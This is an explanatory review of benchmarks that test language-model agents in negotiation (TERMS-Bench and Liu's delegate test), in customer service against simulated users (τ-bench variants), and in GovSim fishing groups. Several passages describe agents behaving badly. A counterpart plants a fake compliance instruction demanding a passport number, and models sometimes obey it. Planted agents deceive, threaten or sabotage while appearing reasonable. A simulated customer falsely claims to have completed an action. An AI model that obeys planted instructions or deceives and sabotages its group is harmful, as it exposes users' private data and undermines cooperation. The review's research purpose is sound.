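Suppose the seller and buyer from the first example have ten rounds and an allowed price range of $0 to $1,000. The seller is neutral, with an urgency of 0.5 and *w* = 0.5. Without noise, a middling opening puts its first price at $655.

The buyer offers $450, which is $50 above the seller's limit, so *x* = 0.05. The number inside σ is 0.3 + 0.5 − 1.37 = −0.57, which gives a 36 percent chance of acceptance. If the seller refuses, λ is 0.12 + 0.14 = 0.26, and the seller gives up 26 percent of the $255 between its price and its limit. It now asks for $589. The buyer raises its offer to $500 and then holds:

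| Round | Seller asks | Buyer offers | Chance that the seller accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $655 | $450 | 36% |
| 2 | $589 | $500 | 50% |
| 3 | $540 | $500 | 55% |

If the seller refuses a third time, it asks for $507. A deal at $500 gives the buyer half the surplus. A buyer who accepted $589 in round 2 would also have made a deal, but would have received only about 6 percent of the surplus.

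The formulas also show how to beat this seller. A buyer who knew the $400 limit could offer $410 in every round. The seller would accept 31 percent of the time in round 1 and more often later, with a 93 percent chance of accepting within five rounds. A deal at $410 would give the buyer 95 percent of the surplus. Offers that are too low also carry little risk at first, because the seller can't walk away before round 5. So a good buyer has to estimate the seller's limit and be willing to keep making low offers.

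### Six families of counterpart

Zhang and colleagues grouped the counterparts into six families, which use the same formulas with different settings. The first four combine two kinds of pricing with two kinds of language:

| Family | Reaction to the model's concessions | Language | What the family tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Weak | Reflects the stance | Using honest signals |
| Taciturn | Weak | Flat | Learning from prices alone |
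| Expressive | Strong | Reflects the stance | Telling a fixed stance from a reaction |
| Strategic | Strong | Flat | The same, without help from language |
| Stochastic | Moderate, with noisy prices | Weakly related to the stance | Not reading too much into noise |
| Adversarial | Very strong | Always tense and pressing | Coping with a hard bargainer |

In the adversarial family, 80 percent of counterparts are aggressive. Suppose a buyer has been raising its offer by $50 a round. The neutral candid seller in the example would still concede 23.5 percent of its remaining distance each round, but an aggressive seller from the adversarial family with the same urgency would respond to those raises by holding firm, conceding only 3 percent. The adversarial seller is also less likely to accept offers from a buyer that the program counts as rigid. The $50 raises meet that definition because they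 are less than a tenth of the price range.

### Nearly every deal closed, at very different prices

The researchers tested 13 language models on the same 1,800 negotiations, 300 per family. Each model was the buyer in half and made the first offer in half. In a third of the negotiations, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so the right result was no deal. For comparison, the researchers used three simple programs that conceded a fixed percentage of the distance to their own limit each time.

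| Negotiator | Possible deals closed | Share of surplus when a deal closed | Share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.601 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Program conceding 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

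The overall share counts a missed deal as zero, so it is the product of the other two columns. Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95 percent of the possible deals, and almost none agreed to a deal when there was no surplus. A test that counted only deals would rank Doubao first among the models, although Doubao gave away nearly half the surplus. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, did worse than all three simple programs.

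Because the script is known, the researchers could also calculate a nearly optimal reference policy for playing against it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76 percent of this policy's result, which implies that the policy takes roughly nine tenths of the surplus. That fits the example above, where a patient, well-informed buyer could take nearly all of it.

### Did friendlier language cost the models money?

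All 13 models earned less with the candid and expressive families than with the taciturn and strategic ones, even though language that reflects the counterpart's stance should help a model that can use it. The difference ranged from 0.009 of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Most models scored lowest against the adversarial family, while noisy prices and language did little harm.

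Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure also disrupted their bargaining. The first claim is plausible because the script makes a conciliatory seller in the candid family more likely to accept an offer from a buyer who has barely conceded. Responding to that seller's warmth with a large concession is therefore a mistake. It might be less of a mistake with a person, who may remember the favor next time.

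The differences between families may partly reflect chance, however. Candid and taciturn counterparts share the same pricing formulas, as do expressive and strategic ones. But the formula for the random seeds includes the family, so the simulator appears to draw stance, urgency and opening price separately for each family. The taciturn sellers may just have been more urgent than the candid ones. The published margins of error imply that chance could produce a difference of about 0.03 between two groups of this size. Every model also faced the same draws, so an easy set of taciturn counterparts would have raised all 13 scores together. The agreement among the models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 13 separate experiments would be.

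For nine of the models, the difference exceeded the margin of error, so there is probably some real effect, but its size is less certain. When the researchers reran 11 of the models with prices based on 831 Amazon products, the difference moved toward or past zero for all of them. The median shift was 0.040, which is most of the largest original difference. The models in this version also saw each product's usual price, which may have been a better guide than the seller's tone.

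*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) makes a better-matched comparison by having a scripted counterpart play the same situation with several tactics, some of which change only its words. A language model bargains with this counterpart on a person's behalf over things like refunds, medical bills and rent. To succeed, the model must get the right outcome without exceeding its authority or revealing private information. Across 17 openly available models, success averaged 38 percent with a cooperative counterpart. False urgency ("this offer is about to expire") and invented rules made no significant difference. Pretexts for asking about private matters lowered success by 3 percentage points, starting from an extreme price and conceding slowly lowered it by 7, and stonewalling lowered it by 9. The largest drop, 12 points, came from another tactic that changed only the counterpart's words. The counterpart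 planted an instruction in its message, such as a fake compliance check demanding a passport number, and the models sometimes obeyed it.

These results are a reason to doubt that ordinary bargaining talk does much damage when it contains no planted instructions. They are still compatible with the TERMS-Bench results, because a model might ignore a false deadline and yet be too generous to a friendly seller. Tone had larger effects in experiments where the counterpart was also a language model. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that general-purpose models acting as buyers earned almost nothing against a seller who begged, while a buyer trained for bargaining still made a profit. However, telling a language model to beg for a higher price may also change the prices it asks for, and this kind of test can't separate the effect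 of those prices from the effect of the begging.

### Correct beliefs, and little improvement

A model could earn too little because it misjudges the counterpart or because it judges correctly and then makes poor offers. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues gave some models extra information and repeated the negotiations:

1. In the *base* condition, the model works everything out from prices and messages.
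2. In the *correct-beliefs* condition, the simulator calculates what a perfect reasoner would believe at that point and tells the model. The summary includes the expected reservation price, a range that contains it with 90 percent probability, and the probability of each stance.
3. In the *revealed* condition, the simulator tells the model the counterpart's actual reservation price, urgency and stance.

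The researchers then split the gap between the model's base result and the reference policy into three parts:

U(reference) − U(base) = [U(beliefs) − U(base)] + [U(revealed) − U(beliefs)] + [U(reference) − U(revealed)]

They call the parts inference, uncertainty and control. As percentages of the whole gap, they came out as follows:

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
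| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Giving the models correct beliefs closed less than a fifth of the gap for every model in the table, and it made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. One reason is that even a perfect reasoner remains unsure of the counterpart's limit, which is what a buyer most needs to know. Another is that a model may be unable to act on the information. The summary doesn't include the fact that a conciliatory seller rewards firmness.

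The negative figure for Claude Opus 4.7 means that, once it knew the counterpart's traits, it beat the reference policy, which is meant to be optimal. The reference policy never learns those traits and has to act on beliefs about them, so the revealed condition gives the model more information than the reference policy has. Zhang and colleagues read the small control figures for Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 as a sign that these models act well on what they know, but a player who knows the seller's limit should beat one who has to estimate it.

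A fairer comparison is between the reference policy and the model with correct beliefs, since both have nearly the same information about the counterpart. By that measure, 99 percent of the gap remains for Opus 4.7 and 82 percent for Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.6, while GPT-4o-mini's gap is larger than the original. Most of the shortfall is therefore a failure to act well under uncertainty. This comparison is still somewhat harsh on the models, because the reference policy also has the script's formulas, including the rule that the seller can't leave before the halfway point. An experienced human negotiator who had never seen the script would also do worse than the reference policy.

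Another experiment supports the same conclusion without a scripted counterpart. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a Qwen model negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms to settle, such as price, color and warranty. They varied which side received a ranked list of the other's preferences. A good negotiator could use the list to concede terms it cared little about and ask for something valuable in return.

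Sellers who received the list described the buyer's preferences more accurately in their written reasoning. But their average result fell by 0.044 on a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal), while the uninformed buyers gained 0.069. With 100 negotiations per condition, the sellers' loss could be due to chance, but the buyers' gain is larger than chance would explain. The sellers seem to have used the list to find out what to give the buyer. They tended to move their offers toward what they thought the buyer wanted and got little in return.

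The researchers then required both sides to list, before each offer, what they would concede and what they would ask for in exchange. The agreements were no more efficient, and when both sides had the lists, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 percent. Because both sides were language models, Cosentino and colleagues couldn't have told from the prices alone that the sellers were too accommodating, so they had to compare each offer with the reasoning behind it.

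### The model mattered more than the counterpart

Each model bargained in much the same way with all six TERMS-Bench families, although the families were meant to expose different weaknesses. Some models opened with an extreme price and held to it, some opened that way and then conceded, and others settled quickly. Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five such styles, and no model changed style between families. Scores also varied much less across families than across models. Among the 12 stronger models, the best and worst differed by 0.172 of the surplus, nearly three times the largest effect of informative language.

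A stable style makes the results easier to trust, since a ranking based on six families is unlikely to depend on one of them. It is also disappointing for a method that relies on changing the counterpart, because no strong model failed against one family the way KataGo failed against the cyclic attack. This may be because the models are robust, but the six families are also fairly similar. All are settings of one formula, all eventually move toward their limit, and the researchers chose the settings by hand rather than searching for the ones that hurt a particular model most.

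Grouping the negotiations by difficulty revealed more than grouping them by family. The researchers counted a negotiation as harder if the surplus was small, the counterpart was aggressive or the model was under more time pressure than the counterpart. Every model's share fell by 27 to 58 percent from the easiest fifth of negotiations to the hardest. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from first place to fifth and GLM-5.1 fell seven places, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B took the top two places. The models that did best on average had apparently relied on large surpluses.

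### What the script leaves out

The scripted seller remembers at most the buyer's last few concessions. It doesn't learn what kind of buyer it is facing, so a buyer who keeps offering $410 will almost certainly get that price eventually. A human seller might notice the pattern and refuse on principle, or find another buyer. A high score on TERMS-Bench may therefore partly reflect stubbornness that would backfire elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues based the script's components on bargaining research but did not fit them to records of people, and they present the benchmark as a diagnostic tool rather than a realistic simulation. The Amazon version preserves most of the ranking, but it changes only the prices and product descriptions, so it can't address the script's weakness against stubborn buyers.

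The scripted prices also don't depend on what the model says. If a buyer announced that it would pay up to $600, the seller's next price would be the same as if it had said nothing. In Liu's test, if a model reveals its client's limit, the counterpart offers exactly that amount and won't move. Liu wrote a simple rule-based agent that captured 70 percent of the available surplus on average, then added one sentence stating its limit, and its share fell to zero. The same sentence cost two language models about 30 percent of the surplus in negotiations that still ended in a deal. The 17 models gave away the limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, a fault that doesn't affect prices in TERMS-Bench. Liu acknowledges that the penalty is harsher than most language-model counterparts would impose, since they often fail to exploit a limit they know.

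TERMS-Bench also leaves out lying. Its messages can be tense or pressing, but they have to be consistent with the price the program has chosen. In Liu's benchmark, a private seller may claim that an offer is final and then give way after two firm refusals, and a company may say there is no way to appeal when there is one. Models tried to appeal in only 56 percent of the negotiations in which a company stonewalled. A script can include bluffs like these because its author decides in advance which statements are false. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studies unscripted lies by letting two language models bargain. It varies which of them knows the other's limit and judges how honest and how gullible each one is, but this setup makes both sides unpredictable again.

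A tester can add variety and still keep the counterparts fixed by using several programs that work on different principles. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) does this by testing nine language models against the same four bargaining programs. A model whose style works against one formula at six settings might do much worse against a program that plans its offers differently.

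## Customer-service agents facing different simulated customers

A scripted bargainer always follows its formulas, and what it says doesn't affect its prices. Customer service is harder to script because what the customer says determines what the agent should do, so developers usually have a second language model play the customer. This *simulated user* works from private written instructions, and it may leave something out, ask for the wrong thing or reveal information too early. When the agent's score falls, the agent may have handled a plausible customer badly, or the simulated user may have broken its instructions.

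### How τ-bench scores a conversation

Most research on this problem uses the benchmark from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025). The agent under test works for an online shop or an airline. It has tools for looking up and changing records, and it must follow a written policy. The simulated user explains what it wants over several messages. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct final version and checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the task requires. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

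Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, give an example from the retail tasks. A customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no clicky keyboard comes in full size with RGB backlighting, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. Suppose the shop has no such keyboard, and consider three simulated users:

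- One answers questions as they come, so the agent has to find out what the customer will accept. A good agent passes.
- One gives all the details in its first message. The agent has less to do, but the final database is the same, so it passes too.
- One leaves out the condition and accepts a keyboard without backlighting. The database is now wrong, and the agent fails even though it did what the customer asked.

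*τ²-Bench* (2025) extends the benchmark by giving customers their own tools. A telecom customer, for example, may have to turn off airplane mode on a simulated phone while the agent gives directions.

### Seven customers for the same agent

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) used GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. They ran 375 telecom, airline, retail and banking tasks once with each of seven customer models. They also graded the customers on about six criteria per task, which a language model derived from the customer's private instructions. Examples include not inventing facts and not revealing information before the agent asks for it. A customer model's fidelity is the share of its conversations in which it met every criterion.

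| Customer model | Agent's mean score | Customer's fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 |
| Gemma-31B | 0.737 | 0.845 |
| Gemma-26B | 0.720 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 0.599 |

The agent's score varied by 15 percentage points although the agent stayed the same. In retail, it ranged from 0.588 to 0.886. Each task was run only once, so chance could move each mean by about four points in either direction. The gap between the top and bottom rows is real, but the order of the middle rows is not reliable. Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller effect when the agent was GPT-4o. Over three runs of the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0 percent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

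The choice of customer model doesn't always matter this much. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tests agents that can ask a simulated user for help when they get stuck. The agent's main score had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across the different models used to simulate the user. A simulated user who mostly answers questions has fewer chances to lead the conversation astray than one who has to pursue a goal.

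### Why the agent's score can't identify a good customer

For each kind of customer error, Jain and Sandhu compared the agent's pass rate with and without the error, keeping the customer model and domain the same. In 134 cases, customers strayed from their goal by stopping early, giving up or accepting an outcome that their instructions ruled out. The agent's pass rate was 0.515 lower on average in these cases. Customers revealed information too early in 480 cases, but this lowered the pass rate by only 0.043. In more than half of the comparisons, the agent did better when the customer revealed information too early.

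The 0.515 figure may overstate the harm customers cause, since a customer may also give up because the agent is already failing. But the difference between the two kinds of error makes sense, because an error affects the τ-bench score only if it changes the final database or the facts the agent reports. For example, a customer changes the database by accepting the wrong keyboard, but not by giving an order number without being asked.

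An agent can score high with a customer that follows its instructions or with one that makes the task easier. Customers broke at least one instruction in 24.4 percent of the conversations that the agent passed. On the telecom tasks, the agent scored 0.947 with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but fidelity was 0.474 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.737 for GPT-4.1-mini. In one telecom conversation that the agent passed, Gemma-26B, playing the customer, said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

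These errors matter even when the score stays the same, because they change the agent's task. In passed conversations, the agent made an average of 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer revealed too much. A developer learns little from those passes about whether the agent can find out what a customer needs.

The fidelity grades also miss some errors. In telecom, Jain and Sandhu could check the record of what the simulated customers did with their phones. The customer skipped a required action in 54 of 658 conversations, and in 23 of those 54 it was still graded as meeting every criterion.

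### How people behave as customers

A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer. They covered all 165 τ-bench tasks three times, each time with different people, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. GPT-4o shows some of the differences:

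| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People usually gave information in small pieces. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed only those, and the agent failed to find the account. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered the same question in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The conversation took three turns with GPT-4o and eight with the person.

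The models asked for clarification and expressed doubt either too often or too rarely. GPT-4o hedged even when its instructions were clear. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, expressed uncertainty in only 3.0 percent of its messages. It expressed certainty in 10.6 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for people.

People also pushed back more bluntly. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking, and the person twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the customer in the same task, apologized and then told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip. Zhou and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, and their measure of how customers react to errors is rough because it counts certain words in every message, whether or not the agent has made a mistake.

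The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. Most general-purpose models produced higher success rates than people did, which Zhou and colleagues describe as an "easy mode". The four models trained to imitate users or humans produced lower success rates, but the researchers attribute these to poor instruction-following, so they aren't evidence of greater realism. A simulated customer that gives too much away but sometimes abandons its goal could even produce the same 63.6 percent success rate as people, because the two faults could offset each other.

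Stronger models do not necessarily make more human simulated users. Zhou and colleagues scored how closely simulated users matched people on an index from 0 to 100, which combined behavior, agent success and survey answers. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, well above the much stronger Claude Opus 4 at 59.2. The researchers also told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. Some of its habits became more like people's, but others overshot, and its score on a set of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

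Paid volunteers playing a role also differ from real customers. The researchers used an automated judge to keep only the conversations in which volunteers followed their instructions with reasonable effort, so the final data probably contain fewer careless customers than a real shop would have.

### Different groups of people

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. The Americans were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. Participants in the other countries were all between 18 and 34. Each participant completed four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

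The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many of five runs the agent passed with a simulated user. They then calculated the average gap between success with people and success with the simulated user across the six levels. For participants aged 18 to 34, the results were:

| Participants | Agent's success | Average gap from simulated user |
|---|---|---|
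| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6 percent of Standard American English speakers' tasks and 39.4 percent of African American Vernacular English speakers' tasks. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though only 22 people in this age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The dialect difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A test with one simulated user can't reveal a difference like this.

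The gaps from the simulated user are less certain. Each group completed only about 27 conversations at each difficulty level, so chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly seven points even if the simulated user were perfect. The difficulty levels are also noisy. On the tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with US participants 30.8 percent of the time, but it might have passed some of those tasks in another five runs with the simulated user. When the researchers reran the tasks with a less polite simulated user, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level.

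### Impatient, vague and talkative customers

A tester can also make simulated users difficult on purpose. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, created four kinds of difficult customer. Unlike tests that only edit the text of a request, these change how the customer behaves throughout the conversation. The researchers tested five language models as agents on 157 τ-bench tasks and 89 travel and restaurant booking tasks from a dataset called MultiWOZ. The table gives the average loss across the five, as a percentage of their success with a cooperative customer:

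| What the customer does | Loss on booking tasks | Loss on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Chats about other things and complains if ignored | 31% | 28% |
| Sends very short or unfinished messages | 24% | 11% |
| Also asks for services the agent can't provide | 13% | 11% |
| Gets angry after delays or failures | 8% | 13% |

Small talk hurt the agents' performance more than anger did. Agents either kept chatting and left the booking unfinished, or ignored the small talk and had to deal with customers' complaints. Angry customers made all five agents apologize much more. Each agent could take only 30 steps, so chatting and apologizing used up steps that the task needed. Some of these drops in performance might be smaller without that limit.

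The averages combine agents that were affected very differently. The success rate of GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the five, fell from 45.5 to 39.5 percent on τ-bench with talkative customers but barely changed with angry or vague ones. It fell further, to 33.8 percent, with a customer who was both angry and talkative. GPT-4.1-nano fell from 12.0 to 6.8 percent with talkative customers. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the sizes of these losses may not apply to current agents.

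Shim and colleagues counted a result only if the difficult customer had given the agent all the information it needed. A separate program tracked which parts of the goal the customer had mentioned and made it supply the rest before the conversation ended. Another language model then checked the whole conversation, and the researchers discarded and reran any with information missing. They also excluded eight τ-bench tasks in which the right answer was to transfer the customer to a person, because agents transferred difficult customers far too readily and could have passed those tasks for the wrong reason.

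Most of the losses therefore came from agents failing to handle customers who had told them what they wanted. Training can reduce this weakness. A small model trained only with cooperative customers succeeded on 91.6 percent of booking tasks with such customers, but only 61.2 percent when the customer also asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult customers to the training data raised the second figure to 85.7 percent without lowering the first. But the tests used the same four customer behaviors as the training, so they don't show how the model would handle a new kind of difficult customer.

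### Agent error or customer error?

Rerunning faulty conversations works when the tester knows exactly what the customer must say. Other studies let the faulty conversations stand and look for the cause of each failure afterward. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched by task difficulty, and decided who was responsible:

| Cause of failure | Simulated users | People |
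|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Even with simulated customers, the customer alone caused 40 percent of the failures. A developer who blamed the agent for every failure would often try to fix the wrong thing.

People caused an even larger share through misunderstandings, ambiguity and following only part of their instructions. Agents will face such mistakes, so a test that removes every customer error would be unrealistic. It makes sense to discard a conversation in which a simulated user invents an order number that no customer would have. But if a customer misremembers which order contains the keyboard, a good agent could check the account and ask.

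τ-bench can't make this distinction on its own, because it accepts only one final database. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures. They also judged a third of its passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. So a lower score with people doesn't necessarily mean that the agent served them badly.

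*τ²-Bench* tests part of the agent's ability separately with a no-user mode, which removes the customer and gives the agent all the tools, including those the customer normally controls. If the agent solves a task alone but fails with a customer, the problem lies in their communication. This comparison can't show which of the two communicated badly.

Several benchmarks therefore check whether a customer's error was serious enough to change the result. For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), two people with customer-service expertise labeled every customer message in 194 conversations. Only four conversations, about 2 percent, contained an error that could have prevented a correct agent from succeeding. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, used a language model to look for errors in the same way. In one set of conversations, the customer model that its developers chose made an error in 62.8 percent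 of cases and a result-changing error in 23.9 percent. These rates aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks differ in language, tasks and type of judge, but they show that a low error rate in one benchmark doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. Customers may also do worse in long conversations. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports that simulated users typically depart from their instructions in the later stages.

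Making a simulated customer seem more human can increase the share of failures it causes. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) tested several ways of giving simulated customers a personality, comparing the results with 483 conversations in which people played the customer. A language model attributed each failure to the agent, the customer or the environment. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer, one method made the conversations much harder for a judge to tell from human ones than the ordinary prompt did. But the agent's success rate differed from its rate with people by 34 percentage points, compared with 21 for the ordinary prompt, and the share of failures caused by the customer differed by 67 points, compared with 12. The paper's own method reduced these gaps to 12 and 6 points.

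All these checks depend on noticing when a simulated customer isn't behaving as intended. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this by deliberately introducing ten faults into simulated users who asked agents to build things like web apps and games. The faults included changing the users' goals and making them stop early. Methods adapted from three earlier studies detected only five or six of the ten faults, and their combined scores rated users who approved broken work above normal ones. None detected a user told to favor one particular agent, although this changed how the agents ranked. The team's own method detected all ten faults, but they designed it after seeing what the others had missed.

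## Teams and markets with uncooperative or dishonest members

In a team or a market, agents react to each other, so one badly behaved member can change how all the others behave. To study this, researchers make one language-model agent in a group greedy, dishonest or faulty, leave the others unchanged, and test how the rest of the group responds.

### One greedy fisher

Several of these tests use GovSim, a simulation of shared resources introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). In its fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, the simulator reveals the catches, and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most 12 months. A group that starts with a full lake can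 take 50 tons a month indefinitely, because the other 50 double back to 100.

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, made one agent in a group of four uncooperative in one of six ways:

- **Greedy exploitation:** it takes more than its share, often while sounding polite.
- **Strategic deception:** it makes cooperative promises that it plans to break.
- **Threats:** it demands a large catch and threatens to empty the lake if anyone objects.
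- **Punishment:** it harms members who break a rule, even at a cost to itself.
- **First-mover advantage:** it takes a lot early, so the others have to accept what is left.
- **Panic buying:** it overfishes because it fears that the others will do so first.

Before each run, a language model wrote five plans for the chosen behavior, each specifying a catch and a message for every month. The software discarded plans that broke the rules and picked the best one left, based partly on how persuasive and hard to detect it was. After each month, it revised the rest of the plan to fit what had happened.

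In one of these plans, a greedy agent takes 25 tons every month. Suppose the other three take 10 tons each, the average in cooperative groups of GPT models. The total catch is then 55 tons a month, so the lake's fish stock falls from 100 tons to 90, 70 and then 30, and runs out in the fourth month. The others could prevent this by cutting their catches to 8 tons each, for a total of 49. But the greedy agent would then get three times as much as anyone else, so the test partly measures whether a group will accept an unfair deal.

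The table shows how many months the resource lasted on average. The right-hand column combines all six behaviors.

| Model | Everyone cooperative | One uncooperative member |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarize their results as perfect stability over 12 rounds when everyone cooperates, and collapse within one to seven rounds when one member doesn't. But only the two GPT models were perfectly stable when everyone cooperated. Mistral 7B's groups failed in the first round even without an uncooperative member, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of adding one. Groups of GPT-5-mini lasted all 12 rounds in a fifth of the runs with an uncooperative member, so collapse wasn't certain either.

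With GPT-4.1-mini, greedy and first-mover agents depleted the lake fastest. The lake lasted longer with a deceptive agent, and longest with a punishing one, which overfishes only after another agent does.

In GPT-4.1-mini groups with one uncooperative member, 34 percent of catches were above the sustainable level. That member made only a quarter of the catches, so some of the other three must have exceeded the level too. It isn't clear whether they raised their catches in response or kept taking their usual amount as the fish stock shrank.

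Piatti and colleagues tried a milder change. Four GPT-4o agents managed a resource for three months, and then a fifth agent joined and pursued only its own profit. The share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. With 15 runs in each condition, that is a drop from eight to five, which could easily be due to chance. The average amount each agent collected fell more clearly, from 66.0 to 34.8 units. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, and the others persuaded it to take less.

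A group could also expel a member who overfishes. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups of five agents write laws for the lake as short programs and vote on them. Even with enough fish for everyone and no planted troublemaker, only 52.5 percent of groups that could not expel members lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 75.0 percent of groups that could.

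But the agents rarely used the power to remove anyone. Across all the lakes Rehm tested, 35.4 percent of proposals to limit catches passed, compared with 1.6 percent of those whose preview named a member to be removed. In many of these runs, the lake couldn't feed everyone, so the agents were deciding whom to sacrifice. They might be more willing to expel a member who had overfished.

### Adversaries that drift back to cooperation

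A group may cope well with an uncooperative member because that member cooperates more than the test intended. Language models told to sabotage a group don't always keep it up. In one simulation, ten agents invested shared funds for 30 rounds under different voting systems, and some of them were told to run the funds down while appearing reasonable. These saboteurs drifted back toward cooperation, and the group's decisions broke down only when saboteurs made up a very large share of its members. Because the sabotage was so weak, the simulation doesn't show whether voting protects a group.

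In the fishing example, a small drift in the greedy agent's behavior can reverse the result. If it takes 20 tons a month instead of 25, the group's total is exactly 50 and the lake stays full for all 12 months. The group passes the test even though the other three members have done nothing differently.

Testing with only a simple adversary can make a group seem much sturdier than it would against a better planner. Kulshreshtha and colleagues rated GPT-4.1-mini groups on an overall health score, with 100 for a fully cooperative group. When the uncooperative agent followed a single unchecked plan, the group scored 51.1. Choosing the best of several plans lowered the score to 27.0, discarding invalid plans lowered it to 23.0, and revising the plan every month lowered it to 16.1. These figures are only a rough guide, because applying the paper's formula to its other published results gives some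 health scores that are higher than the listed ones and some that are lower.

The team also had people read 30 of the simulated conversations, and the readers found the intended behavior in 29. This check is useful but doesn't show how strong the behavior was. A tester can also report the adversary's actual catch each month and compare the results with those from a simple program that always takes 25 tons, so its behavior can't drift.

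An agent can show restraint without drifting from its goal. In the test by Piatti and colleagues, the newcomer's goal was to maximize its own profit. A healthy lake yields more profit in the long run than an empty one, so giving in to the group was consistent with that goal. If the newcomer had been instructed to destroy the lake, the same restraint would have meant that the test had failed.

### A teammate who cheats

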